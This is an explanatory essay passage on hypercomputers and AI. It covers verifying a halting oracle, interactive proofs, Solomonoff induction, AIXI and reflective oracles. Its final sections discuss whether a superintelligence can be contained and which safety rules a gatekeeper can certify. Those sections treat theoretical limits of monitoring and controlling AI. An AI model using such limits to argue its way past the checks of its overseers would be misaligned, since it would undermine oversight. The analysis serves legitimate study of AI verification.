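**Certificates.** The customer asks for a proof with each answer, in a form that Lean can check. The language models of 2025 were bad at providing such proofs, but a hypercomputer might be good at it. Even so, it could not give a proof of manageable length for every program. Leitsch and colleagues prove that no computable function limits how long the proofs have to be. If one did, an ordinary computer could decide an undecidable problem by searching every proof up to that length. And some programs never halt even though this can't be proved from the accepted axioms.

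An ordinary program that goes through all possible proofs would eventually find every certificate the box can print. A Turing machine could therefore reach any answer that the customer can check with a certificate, so the answers that only a hypercomputer could give come without one.

The remaining check, suggested by Leitsch and colleagues, is to compare the box's response time with the difficulty of the known proofs. If the box answered just as quickly when the proof was enormous, they would not count this as verification, but it would be a sign that the box worked differently from a program that searches for proofs.

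### Does a finite record prove anything?

Suppose a claimed hypercomputer has given a billion answers and nobody has found a mistake. An ordinary program could have given the same answers by looking them up in a table. Any finite record of answers fits infinitely many computable functions and infinitely many non-computable ones. Leitsch and colleagues call this the ultimate barrier to verifying a hypercomputer. According to the blog post *Oracle Machines and the Verification Problem* (2013), Franchette's *Oracle Hypermachines Faced with the Verification Problem* (2013) similarly concludes that nobody could use a physical oracle machine to prove that hypercomputers exist, because nobody could verify its results.

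The obvious reply is that finite evidence never proves any physical law, and nobody has tested a pocket calculator on every sum it can display. In 2004 Timothy Chow proposed on a mailing list for logicians that computations we can verify by finite observation give us a certainty that others can't. Ord (2004) saw no reason to accept this. He imagined that people had used a halting machine for 1,000 years and checked it against the most powerful ordinary computers without noticing an error, and that a physics which had been stable for just as long explained how it worked. He asked whether Chow would still refuse to accept its answers.

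Ord's reply works well against the table. Someone would have had to fill the table in advance with correct answers to questions that the customer had not yet thought of, and the table gives no reason to expect the next answer to be right. After enough surprising successes, it would be far stranger to believe that the box uses a table than to believe that it is a hypercomputer. Ord's reply works less well against an explanation that the customer should take more seriously, which is that the box runs an ordinary program that is very good at proving theorems. Such a program could keep answering new questions correctly and fail only on cases too hard for anyone to check. A program on ordinary chips could in principle outperform every mathematician, so a box that did so need not be more powerful than a Turing machine.

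So the physical explanation in Ord's story matters more than the 1,000 years. In an earlier exchange on the same mailing list, Shipman (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, argued that we would establish that a device solves the halting problem in the same way as we establish that an ordinary computer works. We would need a physical theory in which non-computable functions are experimentally accessible. If the theory passed its tests, we could derive from it that a particular set-up computes such a function. Vorobey (1998), in a reply under the same title, objected that we normally check computers by proving that an algorithm is correct, and that such a proof doesn't depend on physics.

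Vorobey is right about the algorithm, but we also rely on physics when we trust a chip to carry it out. Shipman's proposal fits some hypercomputer designs quite well. For instance, the accelerating machine's instructions are easy to prove correct if each step really takes half as long as the one before. However, an experiment could confirm this only for a limited number of steps. Physicists often extrapolate beyond their measurements, but this machine's power depends entirely on the steps they couldn't measure.

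### Kosoy's argument and a claim that tests can refute

Kosoy argues that there is a real difference between testing a hypercomputer and testing an ordinary computer, and that it goes beyond the general weakness of finite evidence. For an ordinary function such as multiplication, we can design a test that gets it right in the long run. We work out one correct answer after another, raise our confidence each time the device agrees, and drop it to zero at the first error. No computable test can do the same for a box that is supposed to decide halting. The proof runs roughly as follows:

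1. Suppose that a program questions the box forever and keeps adjusting a confidence level between 0 and 1. The level approaches 1 if the box is right about every program, and 0 if it is wrong about even one.
2. With a perfect box, there is some stage N after which the confidence always stays above 1/2.
3. An ordinary computer can run the same test on invented answers. It tries all possible tables of answers, making them longer and longer, and discards a table when the confidence falls to 1/2 or below after stage N.
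4. Only the completely correct table can survive forever. For any given program, the computer therefore discards all the tables with the wrong answer about it after a finite time. (Otherwise, longer and longer wrong tables would keep surviving, and some of them would fit together into an endless wrong table that survived too.) The answer that is left is correct.
5. The computer would then decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no such test.

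A faulty box could thus give answers that are all consistent with one another. It might print "halts" for the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, this is false, but it doesn't contradict anything that ZFC can prove. If the customer asked whether the machine halts within a million steps, or any other number they could name, the box would correctly print "no".

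Another participant in the discussion answered that if the cleverest scientists kept failing to find an error in the box's answers, it would be reasonable to believe in it, and insisting on a hidden fault would start to look like an excuse. This is a fair view of how scientists choose between theories. Kosoy's theorem rules out a test that would expose every possible faulty box, but scientists don't usually ask for one. They can ignore a rival theory devised only to escape detection.

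Kosoy also accepts that we could gradually become confident that a box is some kind of hypercomputer without knowing which kind. We could do this with a modified task, in which we give the box only programs that output 0 or 1 if they stop. The box must print the output of any program that stops, but may print either digit for a program that never stops. Aaronson calls this the consistent guessing problem, and it is easier than the halting problem. In this task, we can catch any mistake by running the program until it stops.

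No Turing machine can do consistent guessing, because a version of the contrary program D, which takes the machine's prediction of its own output and prints the opposite, would make any candidate fail. So the claim "this box never makes a mistake at consistent guessing" is false of every ordinary computer, and a single observation could refute it. The box's supporters should prefer this claim to the one about halting. But no algorithm can calculate how long we would have to wait for a mistake, so even a box with a long record of no mistakes might be running an ordinary program.

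### How a weak checker can question a strong prover

All these tests assume that the box answers only once. A checker may learn more by asking follow-up questions. Suppose a powerful prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. To test this claim without comparing the networks, the checker secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are different, the prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess, and a false claim will survive 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

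With one prover, a checker limited to polynomial time can verify answers to any problem that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory. Two provers that can't communicate allow it to verify more, because it can check their answers against each other. This setup is enough to check claims about generalised chess.

The provers can also share entanglement, a link between quantum systems that makes their measurements agree in ways that no advance plan could produce, although it can't carry messages. In one simple game, each player receives a random bit and answers with a bit. They win by giving different answers if both received a 1, and matching answers otherwise. They can win at most 75% of the time without entanglement, and about 85% with it.

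It was unclear whether entanglement would help the checker or just help the provers to cheat. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in *MIP∗ = RE* that it greatly helps the checker. The problems whose "yes" answers such a checker can verify by questioning provers who share entanglement (MIP∗) are exactly the semi-decidable problems (RE). They showed how to turn any program quickly into a game of questions and answers. If the program halts, the provers have a strategy that wins every time. If it never halts, no strategy wins more than half the time, so the provers' chance of winning 20 games in a row is at most about one in a million. The checker's work depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs.

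The construction works by compressing games:

1. For each n, start with a game that the provers can always win if the program halts within n steps, and can win at most half the time otherwise. This is easy, because the checker can run the program for n steps.
2. Convert these games into new ones in which the nth game settles whether the program halts within 2ⁿ steps, while the checker's work stays polynomial in n. Roughly, the provers generate the long questions for themselves and prove that they answered them properly, and the checker uses their entanglement to make sure that they did so honestly.
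3. Compressing again would cover 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, and so on. Instead of repeating this forever, Ji and colleagues define a game that is its own compressed version, much as a program can use its own code. That game covers every possible running time.

Although the checker does little work, the provers need a number of entangled quantum bits that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the program's running time. The record six-state machine runs for so long that the quantum bits needed would not fit in the universe. The provers don't have to be hypercomputers, because if a program halts, an ordinary computer with enough time can run it to the end and then search for a winning strategy. Winning the game is therefore evidence that one program halts, but little evidence that the provers can decide halting.

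The protocol can't be adapted to verify that a program never halts. If it could, an ordinary computer could search through larger and larger entangled systems until it found a strategy that won more than half the time. The search would confirm every true claim that a program never halts, which no algorithm can do.

### The companion theorem for "never halts"

Ji and colleagues assume that each prover measures a separate quantum system. A more general model lets both provers measure one shared system, as long as the order of their measurements does not matter. MIPco is the class of problems that a checker can verify when the provers may use this model, and coRE is the class of problems whose "no" answers an algorithm can confirm. Whether a program runs forever is a problem in coRE, because running the program until it halts confirms a "no". Researchers knew that every problem in MIPco is in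 coRE, but *A quantum complexity approach to the Kirchberg Embedding Problem* (2021) still described it as an open question whether the two classes are the same.

Lin's preprint *MIPco = coRE* (October 2025) proved that they are. In the more general model, each program becomes a game that the provers can always win if the program never halts, but win less than half the time if it halts. This would give the checker strong statistical evidence that a program never halts, which is the hardest answer to certify. It would work even for the 215-state machine, although ZFC cannot prove whether that machine halts.

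It is not known whether such strategies are physically possible. For some programs that never halt, no finite quantum system can come close to the winning strategy, because otherwise an ordinary computer could find it by searching. If provers did have such strategies, the original protocol would be unsafe, since they could win too often in some of its games about programs that never halt. An experiment could in principle show which model is right, but Lin notes that the known game for this is impractical because it has about 10²⁰ possible questions and answers. Lin also proves that no algorithm can decide for every game whether the two models give different results.

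### What a careful judge could conclude

One wrong answer would show that the box doesn't decide halting. A long record without errors would justify relying on the box for questions like those it has already answered, and perhaps paying a lot for it. But if nobody knew how it worked, a careful judge should still think it more likely to contain a powerful ordinary program than a hypercomputer, because we know that such programs exist.

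To go further, the judge would have to examine how the box works. According to McLarty (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, refuting Church's thesis would require a provably non-computable function and a procedure that every competent judge agrees will always calculate the function's values in finite time. McLarty doesn't expect this to happen. A physical device would refute only the physical thesis, but the standard also suits that case because it requires agreement about the method as well as a list of correct answers. If the box read its answers from a stored quantity, the judge would also want to know how the answers came to be stored there, as Davis asked about Siegelmann's weights.

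At best, then, the judge could conclude that a well-tested theory of physics implies that the box decides halting, and that nobody has found an error in its answers. That would be a good reason to believe the claim, of the same kind as our reasons for believing other physical theories, though it would rest on a longer extrapolation than most. A company whose AI runs on ordinary chips can't make even this case. The judge already knows how the chips work, so the diagonal proof shows, without any testing, that the AI fails on some program.

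## What an AI with a halting oracle could and could not do

Suppose an AI is an ordinary program except that it has a halting oracle whose answers are always right, leaving aside how anyone could check this.

### One query instead of a search

To answer any decidable question, the AI writes a program that works out the answer, then halts if the answer is "yes" and loops forever if it is "no". It then asks the oracle whether this program halts. The AI never runs the program, so this method works even if a run would take longer than the age of the universe.

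For satisfiability with 100 variables, the program tries all 2¹⁰⁰ settings and halts only if one makes the formula true. The AI can learn with one query whether a solution exists. To find it, the AI makes the first variable true and asks whether some setting of the others still works. If not, it makes the first variable false. After doing the same for every variable, it has a solution, which anyone can check. In the same way, it could find a 256-bit encryption key in about 256 queries, given a message and its encrypted form. A search through exponentially many candidates takes about one query for each bit of the answer.

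The oracle also helps with questions that no ordinary search is sure to settle. For example, the AI could settle Goldbach's conjecture by asking whether the 25-state machine that looks for a counterexample ever halts. If the answer was "never halts", the AI would know that the conjecture is true, even if ZFC could not prove it, but would not learn why. If the answer was "halts", the AI could look for the smallest counterexample by asking whether there is one below 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and then repeatedly halving the range. Finding a counterexample with 1,000 binary digits would take about 2,000 queries.

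The AI could also find the shortest proof of any theorem. It first asks whether a program that searches all the proofs in ZFC would ever find one. If so, it finds the length of the shortest proof by doubling and halving, as before. Next it asks whether some proof of that length begins with a 0. If so, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. It then asks about the second bit, and so on. A proof of a million lines, averaging 50 characters of 8 bits each, would be 400 million bits long, so the AI could find it in a little over 400 million queries. The shortest proof might be harder to understand than a longer one.

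A third use is to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, called its Kolmogorov complexity. The first million binary digits of π look random, but a short program prints them. No algorithm can calculate this length for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could use it to search all strings for one whose shortest program had more than a million bits, and print that string. But then a program of little more than 10,000 bits would have printed it, which is a contradiction.

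The AI can write a program that runs every program shorter than some length L, taking turns between them, and halts if any of them prints the string. It can then learn with one query to the oracle whether such a short program exists. By halving the range of possible lengths with each query, it can find the exact length of the shortest program in about 20 queries for a string of a million bits. It can then find the program itself bit by bit. The earlier contradiction doesn't arise, because a program that searches for a complex string would now have to consult the oracle, so it would not be an ordinary program.

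### What the oracle leaves undone

No method that uses a halting oracle can determine for every program whether it halts on every input, because this question is higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than the halting problem. The AI could use one query to find out whether ZFC proves that a given program always halts, but the program might always halt even if no such proof exists. Likewise, the AI could settle the twin prime conjecture at once if ZFC proves or refutes it, but might otherwise be unable to settle it.

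Other answers are too long to write down. To work out BB(6), the AI could ask which of the 6 × 10¹⁶ six-state machines halt, then find the one that runs longest by comparing the halting machines in pairs and asking which halts first. It could even find the last digit of BB(6). It would ask whether a certain program halts, one that runs this machine, counts the steps and halts only if the count ends in 7, and then try other digits. But it could never write out the whole number, because the digits would not fit in the observable universe.

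The oracle also provides no facts about the world except facts about programs. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continue with 32 if each is double the last, and with 31 if they count the greatest number of regions a circle can be divided into by joining points on its edge. The AI could find the shortest program that fits any set of measurements, but it would need further measurements to check that program's predictions. To learn whether a drug damages the liver, the AI would need data about the drug and livers.

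The oracle also cannot choose the AI's goals. It can find a winning move in chess because the rules define winning. The Alignment Forum article *Unbounded analysis* describes a programmer who wants a chess program to choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". The programmer can't write the code that calculates goodness, because the phrase doesn't specify anything to calculate. An AI told to do what is best for humanity has the same difficulty writing its query. If its designers supply an exact criterion, the oracle will help the AI satisfy it, even if they should have chosen a different one.

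### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and decision-making, often assume machines that nobody could build. *Hypercomputer*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI, calls it exceptionally unlikely that our universe contains a hypercomputer. The term is useful for asking what would follow if people could run some impossible program.

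One such program is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The weight of a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

M(x) is the probability that a universal machine prints x first if we feed it random bits. The probability that y comes after x is M(xy) divided by M(x), where xy is x followed by y. Suppose only two programs fit the data 1111. A 5-bit program goes on printing 1s, and an 8-bit program prints a 0 next. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 8/9.

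Solomonoff induction's predictions converge on the right probabilities if the data come from any computable process, including one with randomness. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite a proof that convergence is fast. If someone who knew the process would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus some multiple of √E.

No algorithm can calculate the predictions exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof:

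1. Suppose that an algorithm could calculate them. A program could then use it to print a sequence that defies every prediction, with a 0 whenever the probability of a 1 is above 1/2, and a 1 otherwise.
2. Each bit it prints had a predicted probability of at most 1/2, so after t bits the weight M of the sequence is at most 2⁻ᵗ.
3. But this program has a fixed length, and its output always fits the sequence, so it contributes the same positive amount to M forever.
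4. For large enough t, 2⁻ᵗ is smaller than that amount, which is a contradiction.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends the method to choosing actions. At each step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a program could generate and gives environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. It calculates the total future reward it can expect from each action if it acts optimally afterwards, and takes the action with the highest total.

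AIXI isn't computable either. If it were, some program could generate an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its usual behaviour. But it would always give this environment some weight w, so it would expect a reward of at least w from acting differently. It would therefore act differently from AIXI, which is a contradiction.

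Both methods have exact places in the arithmetical hierarchy. A quantity is limit computable if an algorithm can produce guesses that converge on it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. These are exactly the quantities that an ordinary machine with a halting oracle can calculate to any chosen precision. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, because an algorithm can run all the programs in turn and add each one's weight when its output turns out to begin with x. A version of M that leaves out programs whose output eventually stops is harder to compute, because deciding whether a program prints forever is like deciding whether it halts on every input.

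AIXI is harder for two reasons. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and no amount of precision confirms a tie. Hutter's original definition for an endless future also counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose that one action pays 1 and then the world ends, while another pays 0.01 and then nothing forever. The original AIXI chooses the second. Leike and Hutter removed both difficulties by counting every reward and accepting behaviour that comes within a chosen margin of the best. Their results for an agent with an endless future are as follows, where the AIXI levels are upper limits:

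| Quantity or behaviour | Level | Is a halting oracle enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M | Σ₁ | Yes, to any precision |
| Predictions from M | Both Σ₂ and Π₂ | Yes, to any precision |
| M without programs whose output stops | Π₂ | Not for some universal machines |
| Original AIXI, exactly optimal | Both Σ₄ and Π₄ | Not for some universal machines |
| Original AIXI, within a margin | Both Σ₃ and Π₃ | Not for some universal machines |
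| AIXI counting every reward, exactly optimal | Both Σ₃ and Π₃ | Not settled |
| AIXI counting every reward, within a margin | Both Σ₂ and Π₂ | Yes |

An AI with a halting oracle could therefore act almost as well as the revised AIXI, although it would need an enormous number of queries.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent has to be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practical research. This is a weak requirement that even the halting problem meets, since an algorithm can guess "never halts" and correct the guess if the program stops. Solomonoff induction tries to meet two plausible demands about computability, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses a diagonal argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam to show that it fails. Sterkenburg also questions whether the approach justifies preferring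 simple explanations and whether it is a useful ideal for machine learning.

### The case for assuming unlimited computing

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the study of such ideals, and the Alignment Forum article uses the history of chess to make the case. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves. No computer could do this, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Shannon understood what sort of work a chess program has to do.

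In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued correctly that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued, wrongly, that no machine could ever play chess, because one move doesn't follow from another by necessity, as the steps of a calculation do. Poe lacked the idea of a search tree. On one view, people who can't describe a program that would solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are, like Poe, confused about the problem itself, and faster computers won't help them.

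The article also warns that the method can mislead. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes are easier to miss. Theorists may also assume away the part they wanted to understand. For example, an AI could make sure its successor keeps the same goals by simulating everything the successor will ever do. But this requires the AI to be larger than its successor, so it doesn't explain how an AI could trust a more capable one. Similarly, Hutter's definition of AIXI keeps the agent separate from its environment, so it doesn't cover an agent that could drop an anvil on its own hardware.

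Arbital's *AIXI* compares the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of physics problems, which is unrealistic but easier to understand than a real ball. The comparison is fair as long as the idealisation leaves the main difficulty in place. Unlimited computing removes the need to decide which calculations are worth running, a difficulty every real AI has. Poe's mistake also doesn't show that a solution in principle must come before a practical one. Engineers have trained language models to write good essays, although nobody has specified what makes an essay good, even for a computer with unlimited power. This kind of idealisation is better suited to finding gaps in a theory, such as the anvil, than to predicting how real systems will behave.

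### How agents can reason about their equals

AIXI considers only environments that a program could generate. Because AIXI itself is not a program, it has no accurate hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI. Theorists can avoid this problem by giving the agents different powers. Arbital describes a pair in which agent Y has the stronger oracle and can predict agent X, while X has stronger axioms and can prove things about Y. But if two AIs have the same halting oracle, neither can always predict the other.

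*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies to illustrate the problem. Each of two players chooses heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs and each has the other's code. If the first is certain to play heads and the second can predict this, the second plays tails. But if the first can predict that, it plays tails too. If each tries to find out what the other will do by running its code, neither ever finishes. Giving both players a halting oracle doesn't help, because the oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use it.

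Their solution is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A player gives it a program, which may itself consult the oracle, and a probability p. The oracle then behaves as follows:

- If the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is "yes".
- If the probability is below p, the answer is "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, with any chance of each.

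A program can ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answered "yes" more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the right answer would always be "no". If the oracle answered "yes" less than half the time, the right answer would always be "yes". To be consistent, the oracle must answer "yes" exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, much as Deutsch's rule for time loops uses a fixed point to avoid contradiction.

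An agent can choose between two actions with a single question to this oracle. Let u₀ and u₁ be the values of the outcomes of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that works out both outcomes and outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. For example, if action 0 is worth 0.8 and action 1 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers "no" and the agent takes action 0. The method still works if outcomes depend on other agents that consult the same oracle.

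When such agents play against each other, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so if a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach. The theory doesn't explain how the players came to share that oracle.

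*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to solve an old problem in game theory. Players who start with beliefs about one another and update them with experience can learn to predict each other, if each gives some probability to the strategies the others are using. But the best response to a set of possible strategies usually falls outside the set. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to all reasonable beliefs about the set. In a repeated game, the players' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium if they know the rules. It also does so if they don't know the rules but regularly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and act as if it were true.

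These strategies are limit computable, so an AI with a halting oracle could carry them out to any precision. It could then reason about other agents that use a reflective oracle, but it couldn't predict every agent that uses a halting oracle.

### Should an AI consider uncomputable worlds?

Solomonoff induction gives no weight to a world that contains a true halting oracle, because no program could generate all the oracle's answers. In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that this is a flaw. Dai imagined aliens who offer to sell us halting oracles and provide a free sample. Our best scientists test the sample and find no fault, but an AI that protects the Earth from fraud declares that the aliens' claim has zero probability and that the sample must have been right by luck. The AI does this because its prior (its probabilities before seeing any evidence)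 covers only computable worlds. Most people would think the claim unlikely at first but would accept that evidence could support it.

A stronger prior would have the same problem with a more powerful device. If the AI also considered worlds with halting oracles, it would give zero probability to a box that solved the halting problem for machines with those oracles. Dai also tried a prior that covers everything with a finite description in set theory, but that prior excludes a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory.

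Dai (2009) offered a more general argument in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Any prior over the whole numbers gives some of them a probability below any given limit, however small, and the smallest of these numbers can be described in a short phrase that says just that. A prior that favoured every number with a short description would have to give this one a higher probability, so no prior can favour them all. Commenters on Dai's later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, objected that the description has to include the prior, and that Solomonoff induction counts only descriptions from which a program can compute the number. Dai accepted the second point but thought that a complete account of induction should count the other descriptions too.

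Yudkowsky replied in 2009 that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume a computable universe. It tries to do as well as any computable way of predicting the universe. If people's reasoning about halting oracles is itself computable, that reasoning is already one of the programs in the mixture. The bound takes one line to derive. If a computable predictor P has weight w in the mixture, then for any data x

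M(x) ≥ w × P(x)

If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, Solomonoff induction's total score is at most log(1/w) worse than P's, where w is the weight it gives P. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the total difference is at most 1,000 bits, however long the data and whether or not a program could have produced them.

Dai answered that good predictions don't guarantee good bets. Suppose the world prints BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. Each round, a player bets on the next bit. A correct bet on 0 pays 1, and a bet on 1 always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰. After the first few rounds, a person can prove that it is best to keep betting on 1, since no program can tell when the next zero will come. But Solomonoff induction assigns a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to a zero at any position with a short enough description, such as twice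 the length of the last run of ones. A player using it will therefore keep betting on 0 at such positions forever, losing the small payment each time. The example is sound, but it needs an uncomputable world and a payoff 2¹⁰⁰ times larger than the alternative.

A commenter on Dai's later post gave a more practical reply, that the AI could learn to rely on the aliens' box. The rule "if the box prints 'never halts', expect the program to keep running" is computable because it takes the box's answers as data, so Solomonoff induction would discover it after enough successful tests. A computable mind could never tell a true halting oracle from a box whose mistakes it could never check, and it would expect the same observations from both. The choice of prior matters to such an AI only if it faces bets like Dai's or its goals depend on something it will never observe.

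## Does undecidability make advanced AI impossible to verify?

Even an AI with a halting oracle couldn't determine, for every program, whether that program halts on every input. Real checkers don't have an oracle, and several papers and news reports have concluded that nobody can ever verify that an advanced AI is safe. This conclusion rests on a theorem about all programs, so the main question is what the theorem implies about one particular AI.

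### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, and published in 1953, that the halting problem is far from unusual. No algorithm decides any non-trivial property of what programs compute. What a program computes is its output for each input, or the lack of one if it runs forever. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Outputs 0 on every input" is such a property. "Has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not a property of what a program computes, because a long program and a short one can compute the same thing, and anyone can decide it by counting. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem:

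1. Choose a non-trivial property, and consider a program that loops forever on every input. Suppose that this program lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, since deciding one decides the other.)
2. Choose a program q that has the property.
3. Given any program p and input x, write a new program r. Whatever input r receives, it first runs p on x and ignores the result. If that run ends, r does what q would do with r's input.
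4. If p halts on x, r computes the same thing as q, so it has the property. If p never halts on x, r never outputs anything, so it lacks the property.
5. An algorithm that decided the property could therefore tell us, by examining r, whether p halts on x. No algorithm can do that for every p and x.

The proof also shows that, whatever the property is, no algorithm can confirm every member of the group that contains the looping program. This is because confirming that r belongs to that group would confirm that p never halts.

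### The argument that containment is impossible

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. They suppose that somebody has already written perfect rules for controlling it. A controller receives a program R and a description D of the state of the world. It must block R if R will harm humans and let R run otherwise, so it has to decide whether R, given D, causes harm.

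No algorithm can decide this for every R and D. Given a Turing machine T and an input I, we can write a program that runs T on I and then calls an operation that harms humans. T only calculates, so running it harms nobody, and the program causes harm exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm that correctly decided harm in every case would therefore decide the halting problem.

To apply this theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can imitate any Turing machine, that its input can include anything a Turing machine could receive, and that it has at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it. They argue that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, can't help because it works only for restricted programs and inputs. It suits train scheduling, they say, but not a machine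 meant to help with epidemics or climate change, which has to take in the state of the world. At best, they say, a checker would have a small but nonzero error rate.

### From every program to one program

The theorem shows that every checker gets some program wrong, but no single program defeats every checker, because any single instance is decidable. In practice, people often prove things about individual programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this objection a month after the paper appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable.

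Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that choosing one AI still leaves many questions, because its input varies. Suppose an AI runs any program it finds in its input and calls the harmful operation if that program reaches an instruction to do so. Predicting what this AI does with each input is then as hard as the halting problem. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

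That is true, but even an AI that runs arbitrary programs could be verifiable, as long as those programs have no access to the harmful operation. For example, an interpreter for a programming language with no instruction for deleting files can run every program in the language, including those whose halting nobody can decide. To prove that it never deletes a file, we only have to check how it carries out each kind of instruction. The reduction itself depends on this distinction when it treats T as harmless because T only calculates.

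CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle, which seems too strong. Nobody designed the six-state machine Antihydra to be difficult. It turned up in a list of all the machines of that size, and no one has been able to determine whether it halts. But engineers can choose not to write code that they can't analyse.

Verifying an advanced AI is still hard. CSER accepts that a complex AI may have consequences that nobody can predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk. The theorem also treats harm as a labelled operation in the code, but an AI uses the same operation to give dangerous medical advice as to give good advice, because both involve printing text. To prove that an AI never gives dangerous advice, someone would first have to define "dangerous" precisely enough for a proof.

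### What a checker can confirm

The most precise recent statement of the limits comes from Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper can take as long as it likes, but it must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks which verdicts such evidence can support for three kinds of rule:

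| Rule | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never do X | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Always eventually answer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes |

If a program breaks the rule "never do X", a record of its run up to the violation proves that it did. But no checker can confirm compliance for every program that follows the rule, because a program might do X only if some other program halts. Confirming that it never does X would then confirm that the other program never halts.

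The rule "always eventually answer" is harder to check, because a checker can't confirm every violation either. A program breaks the rule if it runs forever on some input without answering, and no checker can confirm every case of running forever. To see why a checker can't confirm every case of compliance, take any program p and write a second program that, given input n, runs p for n steps. The second program answers if p is still running and loops forever if p has halted. It therefore answers every input exactly when p never halts, which no checker can always confirm.

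For similar reasons, an observer watching a program's outputs can neither confirm that it follows the rule about secrets nor show that it breaks it. Two outputs that have matched so far may differ later. If the program has published a 0 for one secret and nothing yet for the other, the second 0 may still come.

Pérez-Acle proves a general test for rules about visible behaviour. A checker can confirm every program that follows a rule exactly when both some finite record of each such program's behaviour is enough to show that it follows the rule, and an algorithm can list all the records that are enough. This explains the remark about Rice's proof, because a program that has done nothing visible so far may still do anything, so no finite record can show that it will stay silent.

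The test suggests writing rules that require visible actions from a program, such as "publish a signed statement before acting". A checker can confirm compliance by watching the program obey, but this confirms only that one event. It doesn't establish what the program will never do afterwards, which may be what people care about.

With a halting oracle, the gatekeeper could decide "never do X" for every program, but not the other two rules. Those rules require the next stronger oracle, which is also needed to decide whether a program halts on every input.

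### Four replies and their costs

Engineers already have several ways to get a guarantee, and each gives up something that the theorems require.

**A gatekeeper can require a proof.** Under a scheme called proof-carrying code, the developer supplies each program with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. Finding the proof can be far harder than checking it, and some safe programs will have no proof that the gatekeeper accepts. Pérez-Acle shows that if a set of checking rules takes n bits to write and never approves an unsafe program, it fails to approve some safe program only about n bits long. Adding rules doesn't solve this, because the longer set misses other safe programs. But a developer who can redesign a program until the proof succeeds may only have to do more work, without giving up useful functions.

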